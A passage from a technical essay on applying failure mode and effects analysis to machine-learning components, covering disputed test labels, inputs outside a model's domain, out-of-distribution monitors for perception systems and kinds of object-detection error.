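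All four are arithmetically correct, but the second count is the best basis for the failure mode, "does not confirm a sign that is there". The harm comes from a missed sign rather than a missed image, so the engineer can judge severity by asking what happens to an aircraft after one miss. The rate, 50 in 1,000 approaches, can then go in the occurrence column. Each of the 50 misses is a failure even if the rate is acceptable, as with a valve.

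The other units answer other questions in the analysis.

| Question in the FMEA | Suitable unit | What the analyst may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the effect? | One wrong result that leaves the component | How rarely it happens |
| How often does it happen? | Share of approaches or tasks that go wrong | Conditions in which it nearly always happens |
| What causes it? | Single wrong outputs, grouped into cells of similar inputs | Later steps that make many of them harmless |
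| Is the component good enough to use? | Error rate against its limit, with the size of the test | A rare but fatal kind of error within the average |
| Can people leave it unattended? | All repeats and variants correct | Whether chance or a change in the input caused the mistake |

For the trial, the engineer would first examine the 600 missed images that came in complete runs, then the 360 scattered ones. If most of the 50 approaches had low sun behind the sign, the engineer would enter that in the cause column, and the remedy might be more training images with low sun, a second sensor or a rule against relying on the detector at that time of day. Correcting only the scattered misses would cut the network's miss rate from 8 to 5 per cent, but the aircraft would still miss as many signs as before.

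## Inputs whose correct answer is disputed

Counting missed signs on 1,000 approaches is simple only if someone knows which images show a sign, and engineers usually rely on labels for this. When the model's output differs from the label, the model may be wrong. But the annotator may also have made a mistake, the image may contain too little information for anyone to decide, or competent people may disagree because the categories are vague. An engineer can tell the last three cases apart by asking what would settle the question.

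| Why the label is in doubt | Example | What would settle it | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A clear sign that the annotator labelled "no sign" | A second look at the same image | Judge the output against the corrected label |
| Missing information | A sign so far away that it covers a handful of pixels | A closer image or another sensor | A confident answer is unjustified, even if it happens to be true |
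| Vague category | A person on a skateboard, when the choices include "pedestrian" and "rider" | A decision about what the words cover | Both answers are acceptable until someone decides |

Inputs with missing information are harder to classify, because they still have a correct answer. If there is a distant sign at the airport and the network outputs "no sign", the output is false and the crew gets no warning. An FMEA of the braking system should therefore include the miss, but list the camera or the distance as its cause, since retraining the network on such images would achieve little. By contrast, no improvement to the camera would resolve a dispute over whether a skateboarder is a pedestrian.

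### Slips in the test labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or each of a random sample in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were errors. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the test sets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick sketches.

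In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed the check. Only about half of these were clear mistakes with an obvious correction.

| What most of the five workers saw | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's suggested label, not the original one | 1,428 | 49% |
| Both labels | 597 | 20% |
| Neither label | 293 | 10% |
| No majority for any answer | 598 | 21% |

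When a photograph shows both objects, both answers are right and the test allowed only one, so the correct answer is not really in dispute. Other images may have had no majority because information was missing or the categories were vague, and the workers' votes don't distinguish between these causes. Northcutt and colleagues left out every image without a single agreed label when they recalculated the models' accuracy.

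The corrections did not change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. The test scores these wrong outputs as correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an extreme example among reward models, which score the answers of other models. One agreed with 78 per cent of the labels the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on the test data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

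### Apparent mistakes that a panel accepted

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, started from the model's mistakes instead of the labels. They reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes by a leading classifier on a part of ImageNet for which earlier researchers had accepted several labels per photograph. All five members of the review panel judged each answer that no earlier model had given. They discussed any disagreements and then voted.

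The photograph in the title shows a bagel before baking. Its label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel". The picture contains all the relevant information, and the dispute is only about where one category ends and the other begins. In another photograph, the model identified a yellow car as a taxi, although nothing but its colour marked it as one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and style of number plate. So an image can seem to lack information that a more patient labeller would find.

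The panel concluded that 298 of the 676 outputs (44 per cent) were correct, unclear or compared with a faulty label. That left 378 mistakes. About 40 per cent of those were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. One major mistake was labelling a photograph of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

The panel consisted of the paper's authors, who admit that they are not experts on dog breeds. A more serious weakness is that they reviewed only outputs that the test had rejected, so their review could lower a model's error rate but never raise it. Suppose a test marks a model wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and reviewers find that 20 of those outputs were right. The error rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent. But if 10 of the 950 outputs marked right match a wrong label, the true rate is 4 per cent.

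### Real errors under the bad labels

Bad labels can also hide a model's failures, because people get used to blaming the labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 15 older benchmarks on which the best models had stopped improving at around 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. They gave the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the label. To make cleaned versions, which they called "platinum" benchmarks, they corrected wrong labels and removed questions that contradicted themselves, left out something essential or allowed several answers. One removed question asked whether a baby in a photograph had socks on, which nobody could tell from the picture.

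Excluding the one benchmark that used images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26 answers. Flawed questions were about 12 times as common as errors in the answer key. The effect on the models' scores varied greatly.

| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 |
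| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 |

The remaining errors were real, and some formed patterns clear enough to be failure modes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that 4,422 students on buses with six seats needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20 per cent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed that every remaining error was a bad label would have missed both patterns.

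In 2026 the share of apparent errors that are the model's own still depends on the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors across six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One question required an energy value without specifying a convention, and the two usual conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. In a typical grading error, a program rejected *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent.

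The 19 in 308 figure is weak evidence of how often the model errs in general. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong in every attempt, and the questions a strong model repeatedly fails are likely to include many flawed ones. They also dropped flawed questions from those four benchmarks, so the scores before and after cover different sets. Still, some of the 19 are clear errors. On one question, the model found the three correct numbers in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

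Even a task with a written rule can have a wrong answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax test whose instructions set a minimum of zero for one line of the form. The program that produced the reference answers omitted that minimum, and adding it changed 27 of 300 answers. A model that followed the instructions would have been marked wrong on those 27 questions.

Removing ambiguous questions makes a test fairer, but users will still ask them. A model that confidently answers that the baby is wearing socks is guessing, and the cleaned benchmark no longer contains the question that would reveal this. An FMEA team should therefore keep such inputs in a separate test of whether the model expresses uncertainty.

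### Separating slips from disagreement

When two annotators give different labels, either may have made a mistake, or both may have good reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to tell mistakes from reasonable disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if all the annotators who had given it no longer accepted their own explanations for it.

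The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, and 749 remained. That is still an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so most of the variation was not due to mistakes. The researchers had chosen pairs already known to divide people, so the average for ordinary text would be lower. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a similar balance in two datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and less than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error.

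Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on who reviews it. In one example, annotators read a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, then judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator first judged that the text made the statement false, then withdrew that label on review. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation that the first annotator had given and later rejected. The label is a mistake under the researchers' rule, but it would be a legitimate reading if the other annotators' judgement decided.

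### When dermatologists disagree

Doctors often give several possible diagnoses instead of one, which makes their disagreement easier to study. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, tested classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered likely. Six of them gave these rankings for one patient:

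| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | haemangioma | melanoma |
| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical naevus | |
| 3 | haemangioma | melanoma, melanocytic naevus or bruising | |
| 4 | haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | melanoma | | |
| 6 | haemangioma | melanoma | melanocytic naevus |

The usual way to combine such lists gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. It then scales the totals to sum to 1 and takes the highest as the correct label. If tied conditions each receive the full points for their rank, haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) gets 3.5 points here and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) gets 3.33. The label becomes "haemangioma", which doesn't show how close the result was. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes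 the same criticism of majority votes on blood cells, which don't record that a cell was borderline.

Two classifiers each listed three conditions for this patient. Both lists included haemangioma, so both classifiers pass the usual test. But classifier A, unlike classifier B, left out melanoma, which five of the six doctors had mentioned.

Stutz and colleagues preserved the doctors' disagreement by replacing the single set of totals with 1,000 random sets, all plausible given the doctors' rankings. Melanoma is the leading condition in some of these sets. Classifier A's list contained the leading condition in 70 per cent of the sets under one statistical model and 52 per cent under another. Classifier B's figures were 100 and 99 per cent, respectively.

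At least a quarter of cases had significant uncertainty about which condition should come first. A classifier's overall accuracy could vary by up to 4 per cent between the most and least favourable sets, and the usual single label typically overstated accuracy. When a classifier's top two or three conditions had to match the doctors', accuracy dropped much further and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

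These results depend on how much one trusts the doctors, which nobody can measure directly. With complete trust, the random sets are all identical and the calculation gives the ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for a range of trust levels. They also discussed the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. Asking more doctors about such cases would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

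Doctors can also agree with one another and be wrong. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both AI models and dermatologists often misclassified. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis was 0.61 for ordinary images and 0.08 for the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. If the recorded diagnoses are right, the majority opinion of these doctors would be a poor standard for judging a model on the difficult images.

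### Three rules and a six-to-four split

Once the slips are gone, an analyst still needs a rule for the inputs that divide people. There are at least three candidates:

- **Majority rule:** an output is a failure if it differs from the most common label.
- **Any-labeller rule:** an output is a failure if no qualified labeller would give it.
- **Confidence rule:** an output is a failure if the model's stated confidence in it is far from the share of labellers who agree.

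Suppose ten labellers see the person on the skateboard. Six choose "pedestrian", four choose "rider" and nobody chooses "object". The analyst lets the model's confidence differ from the labellers' share by up to 20 percentage points.

| Model's output | Majority rule | Any-labeller rule | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian", 62% confident | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| "Pedestrian", 97% confident | acceptable | acceptable | failure |
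| "Rider", 55% confident | failure | acceptable | acceptable |
| "Rider", 97% confident | failure | acceptable | failure |
| "Object", 97% confident | failure | failure | failure |

The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On 1,000 images like this one, a model that always answers "pedestrian" with 97 per cent confidence never fails by the majority rule and always fails by the confidence rule. A model that always answers "rider" with 55 per cent confidence does the opposite. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove more generally that two measures of performance will give opposite rankings for some systems and some human ratings, unless one measure always rises when the other does.

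The majority rule is simple, but it also marks competent people wrong. If qualified labellers split six to four, the next one will disagree with the majority about 40 per cent of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A majority among ten people may also be due to chance. If only 45 per cent of all qualified labellers would choose "pedestrian", six or more members of a panel of ten would still choose it about a quarter of the time.

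Under the any-labeller rule, one careless labeller can make a bad answer acceptable, and this becomes more likely as the panel grows. If each labeller has a 2 per cent chance of choosing "object" by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent with ten labellers and 87 per cent with 100. Guerdan and colleagues use a stricter version, which accepts an answer only if at least a set share of people consider it reasonable. They also recommend letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. If labellers may choose only one, the six-to-four split could mean that the two groups firmly disagree, or that all ten found both answers reasonable and had to pick.

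The confidence rule preserves the most information, provided the analyst compares the model with the labellers' full spread of opinion. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one group of artificial examples had labels split 70 to 30. A standard method for adjusting a model's confidence reduced its average error against the majority label from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised its error against the actual spread from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent, because it made the model more certain about examples with disputed labels.

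A model can also describe a dispute well and still choose an answer that a particular expert rejects. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge how urgently patients need care. A physician reviewed GPT-5.4's answers to the 20 most ambiguous cases and rated its account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all of them, but agreed with its choice in ten. The physician agreed with the median judgment of a panel of doctors in six.

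But *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects to scores of this type because accurate confidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. A classifier could correctly report a 40 per cent chance of melanoma and still recommend no further examination. The spread of opinion is also the wrong target when the input lacks information. If six in ten people guess "sign" for a distant blur, but nine in ten such blurs are signs, the model's confidence in "sign" should be 90 per cent.

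For an FMEA, the any-labeller rule with a minimum share seems the best starting point for vague categories, because it doesn't count an answer as wrong over a boundary that nobody has drawn. When information is missing, the confidence rule is more useful, with the facts as its target wherever someone can establish them later. Neither rule accounts for harm. Classifier A listed only conditions that some doctor had named, but it left out the dangerous one. A team that analyses safety should also count it as a failure when a model leaves out a serious possibility raised by qualified people, even if another diagnosis narrowly wins the vote.

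### Whether disputed answers make failure subjective

A sceptic could argue that if the verdict depends on a rule the team chooses, failure is a matter of opinion. For "rider" at 55 per cent confidence, that is largely true. More data about the skateboarder won't settle the dispute, which is similar to the one over how judges should apply OpenAI's behaviour document.

The boundary of failure is vague, but some failures are not a matter of opinion. All three rules count "object" at 97 per cent confidence as a failure. They also count 738 buses as one, if the model outputs the number with confidence, because no competent person who checked the division would agree. Of the 676 apparent mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, 155 were major ones that they expected anyone who knew the categories to reject.

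A team can also measure how much of its test set is disputed, as with the sign detector whose observers agreed on 900 of 1,000 images. Suppose a pedestrian detector's test set has the same proportions, and labellers split six to four on each of the 100 disputed images. The model is confidently wrong on 30 of the 900 agreed images and sides with the minority on 50 of the 100. Its failure rate is 8 per cent by the majority rule and 3 per cent by the any-labeller rule, so the team should choose the rule before the test. The 30 errors belong in the FMEA table under either rule. If the 50 are all skateboarders, and the car brakes for pedestrians and riders alike, a written definition of "pedestrian" would resolve them with less work than retraining the model.

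## Inputs outside the domain the model was built for

A detector that must choose between "person", "vehicle", "deer" and "dog" will output one of the four when it sees a kangaroo, perhaps with high confidence, even though the kangaroo may fit none of them. Engineers say such an input is "outside" what the model was built for, but they use that word for three different conditions, which need separate names.

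An input is out of domain if it breaks a limit in the operational design domain, as a night image does when the model is specified for daylight. An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, as a photograph of a deer in snow does when the developers took all their photographs in summer. An input *x* is unanswerable if the correct output *g*(*x*) is not in *Y*, the set of outputs the model can give. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog".

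These conditions can occur separately or together. Suppose a car's animal classifier can output only "deer" or "dog". Its specification covers country roads by day in any season, but its training images were all taken in summer, some of them at night.

| Image | Within the domain? | Like the training data? | Correct output available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer on a summer day | yes | yes | yes |
| Deer on a summer night | no | yes | yes |
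| Deer in snow by day | yes | no | yes |
| Fox by day, common in the training images but never labelled | yes | yes | no |
| Kangaroo by day | yes | no | no |
| Kangaroo at night | no | no | no |

Whether an input is unanswerable depends on which outputs the model can give. A detector for No Entry signs can correctly answer "no sign" when shown a kangaroo. A language model that answers in free text can nearly always give a correct answer too, even if it is only "I don't recognise this animal". But if a classifier must always choose a category and 1 in 200 of its inputs is unanswerable, its failure rate under Pai's formula is at least 0.5 per cent, however well its developers train it.

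The usual vocabulary makes the conditions easy to confuse. EASA defines an outlier as data outside the range of at least one parameter of the operational design domain. It defines out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution than the training set. Dalla Corte's master's thesis applying EASA's guidance, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), uses "OOD" in a heading for data outside the operational design domain, but expands it as "Out of Distribution" in the list of acronyms. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, also point out that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions of the whole system, while EASA calls those the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" for the learned component.

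### Generated tests and the failures they find

Including inputs from outside the model's domain can inflate a count of failures. Many testers use automatic generators, which alter or create images until a model gives an unexpected answer. If the resulting image shows nothing the model was meant to recognise, testers learn little from the answer about how the model will perform in use.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the model's domain. They contrast neural networks with conventional programs, which often check their inputs. A square-root function for positive numbers should report an error when given a negative one, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car still outputs an animal label.

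The researchers ran five generators against classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. The expected answer was always "5" for the digits and house numbers, and "pizza" for the objects. Each generator kept only images for which the classifier gave a different answer, so it would report all of them as failures. The researchers then recruited 220 people online. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or answered that it showed nothing of the right type. If only one of them found the image valid, the researchers left it out.

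The results for house numbers were the worst. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Generator | Failures reported | Both people saw a digit | Share of those still a "5" | Failures confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 52 | 79% | about 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 70 | 50% | about 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 61 | 46% | about 28 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 67 | 9% | about 6 |
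| DeepJanus | 100 | 46 | 9% | about 4 |

Two assessors checked 500 reported failures and confirmed about 114. About 182 images showed a digit other than 5, so the classifier may well have been right. Another 70 showed no digit, and the assessors disagreed about the remaining 134. Even if all 134 were real failures, the count would fall by about half.

The generators did better on other tasks. For handwritten digits, people judged all of DLFuzz's images valid, and 99 per cent still showed a 5. All 20 of the pizzas from Feature Perturbations still looked like pizzas. Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore kept the right label in 79 to 94 per cent of its valid images, depending on the task. A tester therefore needs people to check a sample from each combination of generator and task before entering the failure count in an FMEA.

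Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs meant to automate this check. Both measure how well a network trained on the model's own training data can reconstruct an image, so they really detect unfamiliar images. They agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, and the disagreements went both ways. DeepJanus drew house numbers as black-and-white outlines, unlike any photograph in the training set. People agreed with one another on 76 of these outlines and read a digit in 46 of them, but one program accepted none of the 76 and the other accepted one. Both programs accepted all of Sinvad's "pizzas", although people agreed with one another on ten of them and saw no real object in four of those.

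### Three ways to assign the failure

Suppose the input is genuine and the model's answer is confident and wrong. On one view, nothing failed, because someone used the component outside its stated conditions. If a mechanic fits a water valve to an acid pipe and the valve leaks, the mechanic is at fault. EASA gives this view some support by accepting in its guidance that a system can't fulfil its intended function outside its operational domain.

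But a developer could then improve a model's record by redrawing its domain. At the imaginary snowy airport, signs half covered by snow accounted for 12 of the 15 percentage points in the sign detector's miss rate. If the developer excludes such signs from the domain, the miss rate falls to 3 in 88, or 3.4 per cent, and the detector meets its 10 per cent limit. This is a real improvement if the crew switch the detector off when it snows and rely on something else, but if they leave it on, they get as many warnings as before.

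EASA expects developers to do more than exclude inputs from the domain. It expects them to detect when data fall outside the domain, keep the component working as intended outside its own domain, and keep the system safe outside the system's domain. It says a combination of these measures may be enough.

Others would say that the model failed to abstain. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described the inputs to catch as those far from any training data that the model nonetheless classifies with high probability. It mentioned a proposal to add a "dustbin" class for them. A more common method gives each output a confidence score *c*(*x*) and passes the output on only if the score reaches a threshold τ. A failure to abstain is then an input for which

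*c*(*x*) ≥ τ and *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*).

This definition works even for unanswerable inputs, because abstaining is the right response to them. But it is only fair to apply it if abstaining was part of the model's intended function. If the model had no way to abstain, its designers are responsible for that omission. A model that abstained on every input would never fail under this definition, so an FMEA should list withholding a correct answer separately.

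A third option is to attribute the failure to the surrounding system, because it let the input through. The car industry's FMEA handbook has a similar convention. Campean and colleagues explain that if a function receives an incorrect input, the analyst treats that as a failure mode of the preceding function. In their example, a camera turns the scene ahead into an image with the required resolution, colours and frame rate, and an AI module turns the image into a speed limit for the cruise control. If a camera defect blurs the image and the module outputs the wrong speed limit, the analyst attributes the failure to the camera.

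The convention works less well when the image accurately shows something unexpected. A sharp, correctly coloured image of a kangaroo, delivered on time, meets all of the camera's requirements. The link before the camera in the chain is the road, which has no function and no row in the table. The handbook also includes noise factors, which are outside influences that affect the input, and Campean and colleagues recommend considering them alongside function failures. Glare and rain fit well there because they hide what the camera should show, but the kangaroo doesn't, because it is part of what the camera should show.

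An analyst can still blame the system if it was supposed to check its inputs. The check is then a component with its own function, usually called a monitor, and someone has to decide what it should detect.

### What a monitor should look for

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject the inputs that a model gets wrong, rather than unfamiliar inputs, which many researchers have built monitors to reject. They call the inputs that a model gets right its scope. Unlike familiarity, the scope has a clear boundary wherever the correct answers are known. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9. It is easy to check whether the classifier was right about each photograph, but hard to say at which step the photographs became unfamiliar.

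To find out how much the choice of target matters, the researchers imagined a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They treated three sets of images as familiar and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes of object, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial examples. They tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could calculate how many of a network's errors the perfect detector would catch.

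Even with new classes, where every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of errors. The errors it missed were ordinary mistakes on familiar images. With altered images and adversarial examples, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

These shares depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and such inputs may be much rarer in use than in the tests. Suppose a model receives 10,000 images, ten of them from new classes, and misclassifies 5 per cent of the rest. It makes about 510 errors, including the ten images from new classes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch those ten, or about 2 per cent of the errors.

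This is a strong argument against measuring safety by familiarity. It is weaker as advice on how to build a monitor, because nobody knows the correct answers while the model is in use, and unfamiliarity may be one of the few available clues. Judging a monitor only by the model's errors also ignores its value in flagging answers that are correct only by luck, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

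EASA faces the same difficulty. It says that checking the limits of a domain can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, and suggests that developers consider an out-of-distribution detector for images. Such a detector would treat unfamiliar inputs as out-of-domain, and the deer on a summer night would pass the check.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for scoring confidence. To show the range of possible inputs, it uses the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears, which may receive a blurred ape, an ape of a breed missing from the training data, a meerkat or a house number. Researchers had tested most of the methods either on images of the same kind as the training images or only on new classes.

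Their measure is the error rate among the outputs that the system keeps, averaged over every possible threshold. The table compares two methods applied to a vision transformer, a type of neural network, on tests built around one collection of small photographs. The simple method uses the highest probability that the network gives to any class. The other measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Lower figures are better. They can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the tests contain different shares of inputs that the network gets wrong.

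| Test images | Highest probability | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, for example by blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, similar photographs | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, another photo collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

No method from the literature beat simple probability baselines across the full range of data sets. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs led most consistently when the new classes came from a very different setting, and less consistently when they resembled the old ones. On the house numbers in the table, for example, another such method came first with 45.2 per cent.

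Jaeger and colleagues ran a test close to the case of an unknown animal. They withheld 40 per cent of the classes in a collection of wildlife-camera photographs from training, then included them in the test. The average error rate was 26.7 per cent when they used the highest probability and 36.0 per cent when they used the distance. It fell to 16.3 per cent when they averaged the probabilities over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each.

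They also found a fault that an FMEA could list as a cause. Computers often store probabilities with too few digits, so many values just below 1 become exactly 1 and the monitor can no longer rank them. On one data set, this raised the average error rate from 0.10 to 0.35 per cent.

The comparison dates from 2022, and some of its networks were small even then, so its figures are poor estimates of current models' error rates. Researchers still consider the underlying problem unsolved for driving. *2COOOL* (2025), the overview of a workshop on hazards that fall outside the usual labels, describes a critical gap in tests of how driving systems handle events missing from their training data.

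### An unknown animal on the road

The workshop grew out of *COOOL* (2024), a collection of 200 dashcam videos whose hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), an entry in the related competition, explains that driving systems are very good at recognising the classes in the large public data sets, such as cars and pedestrians, but that benchmarks limited to those classes leave the systems vulnerable to anything else.

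Suppose a car's specification covers country roads in daylight at up to 80 kilometres per hour. Its model can output "person", "vehicle", "deer", "dog" or "plastic bag", and the car brakes for all of these except plastic bags. At noon, a kangaroo that has escaped from a wildlife park hops onto the road. The model outputs "plastic bag" with 96 per cent confidence, and the car hits the animal.

Anyone who thinks nothing failed has to show that the kangaroo was out of domain, but the situation broke none of the written limits. EASA calls data a novelty if they lie within the domain as written but would have lain outside it if the developers had described the domain correctly, with at least one more parameter. (Guérin and colleagues use the same word for unanswerable inputs.) On EASA's definition, the written domain was too broad because it included a situation nobody had designed the model for,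 although the developers' list of things that might be on the road was too narrow.

They could correct the mismatch by adding kangaroos to the training data and the list of outputs, or by excluding them from the domain. An exclusion protects people only if the car or its operator can enforce it. The car can use a light sensor to enforce "daylight only" and a map to stay out of regions where kangaroos live. But it can't enforce "no unknown animals" without recognising that an animal is unknown, which it failed to do at noon, so that exclusion would only change who is blamed for a collision.

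"Failure to abstain" describes the event better, but abstaining would not have been enough to stop the car. If the software discards low-confidence outputs, the part that controls the brakes receives nothing, as it would on an empty road. The surrounding system also needs a rule for what to do when the model abstains, such as slowing down. If that rule is missing, that system has failed as well.

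Whether the model has failed depends mostly on what it is meant to do. If its job is to name the species, it has no correct answer for the kangaroo, and any name it gives is wrong. For a car, the job is much better described as reporting anything the car must not hit. By that description, "deer" is good enough, because the car brakes, and "plastic bag" is a failure whether or not anyone foresaw kangaroos.

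The choice changes the count. Suppose the car meets 1,000 animals, of which 990 are deer or dogs and ten belong to species missing from the training data. Among the 990, the model confuses deer with dogs 15 times and labels five animals "plastic bag". Among the other ten, it labels six "deer" or "dog" and four "plastic bag". It gives every answer with high confidence.

| How the analyst sees the unknown animals | Failures of the model | Failures elsewhere |
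|---|---|---|
| They were outside its conditions | 20 of 990 | none |
| It should have abstained | 30 of 1,000 | none |
| The system should have stopped the input | 20 of 990 | 10, for the missing check |
| It had to report anything the car must not hit | 9 of 1,000 | none |

The last row has the fewest failures, but they are the nine occasions on which the car did not brake for an animal. The first row includes 15 harmless confusions and omits four of those nine occasions. An FMEA of the car should therefore list "reports no hazard when an animal is on the road" as the failure mode and "species missing from the training data" as one of its causes.

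Retraining the model on pictures of kangaroos would remove that cause for one species. Adding an output for unknown obstacles could also help with the next unfamiliar species, provided the developers test it on animals they held out of the training data.

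## Failure modes defined by the kind of wrong output

The failure mode "reports no hazard when an animal is on the road" identifies a failure by the model's output, much as "unable to open" does for a valve. But Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that a learned component has only one failure mode, "an incorrect output for some input".

Salay and colleagues distinguished faults from failures. Developers can make mistakes in machine learning that have no counterpart in ordinary programming, such as choosing an unsuitable network structure, learning algorithm or training set. But these faults can only raise the component's error rate, so the failure is always an incorrect output. Most failures of ordinary software are also incorrect outputs. They therefore thought that analyzing the failures of a learned component is no different from analyzing those of a program, and that ISO 26262's existing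 recommendations apply.

"Incorrect output" is a good reply to anyone who expects learned models to fail in some wholly new way, but it is too broad for a line in an FMEA. For a pedestrian detector, it covers both a box drawn five centimetres too wide and a child the detector misses. An analyst who grades the line by its worst consequence would have to treat both as fatal. "Valve fails" is too broad in the same way, and the solution in both cases is to divide the line into more specific failure modes.

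### Five kinds of detection error

For each image, a car's object detector sends the rest of the car a set of boxes, each with a class and a position. This output can fail in four ways: the set of boxes can be wrong, a box can have the wrong class, a box can be in the wrong position, or the set can arrive at the wrong time.

| Kind of error | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No box for a pedestrian ahead | The car does not brake |
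| False detection | A "pedestrian" on an empty road | The car brakes hard and another car hits it from behind |
| Confusion of classes | A cyclist labelled "pedestrian" | The car expects the cyclist to move at walking pace |
| Misplacement | A pedestrian's box one metre too far to the left | The car passes too close |
| Late output | A correct box that arrives half a second late | At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7 metres further before it brakes |

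The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on the testers' conventions. Testers usually count an object as found only if the detector's box overlaps the correct box enough. A common rule is that the area the boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide and the detector draws it 20 centimetres too far to one side, the boxes share 40 centimetres of width and together cover 80, so the detection just passes. If the shift were slightly larger, the testers would record both a missed detection and a false one. A car's box, 180 centimetres wide, could be off by 60 centimetres and still pass.

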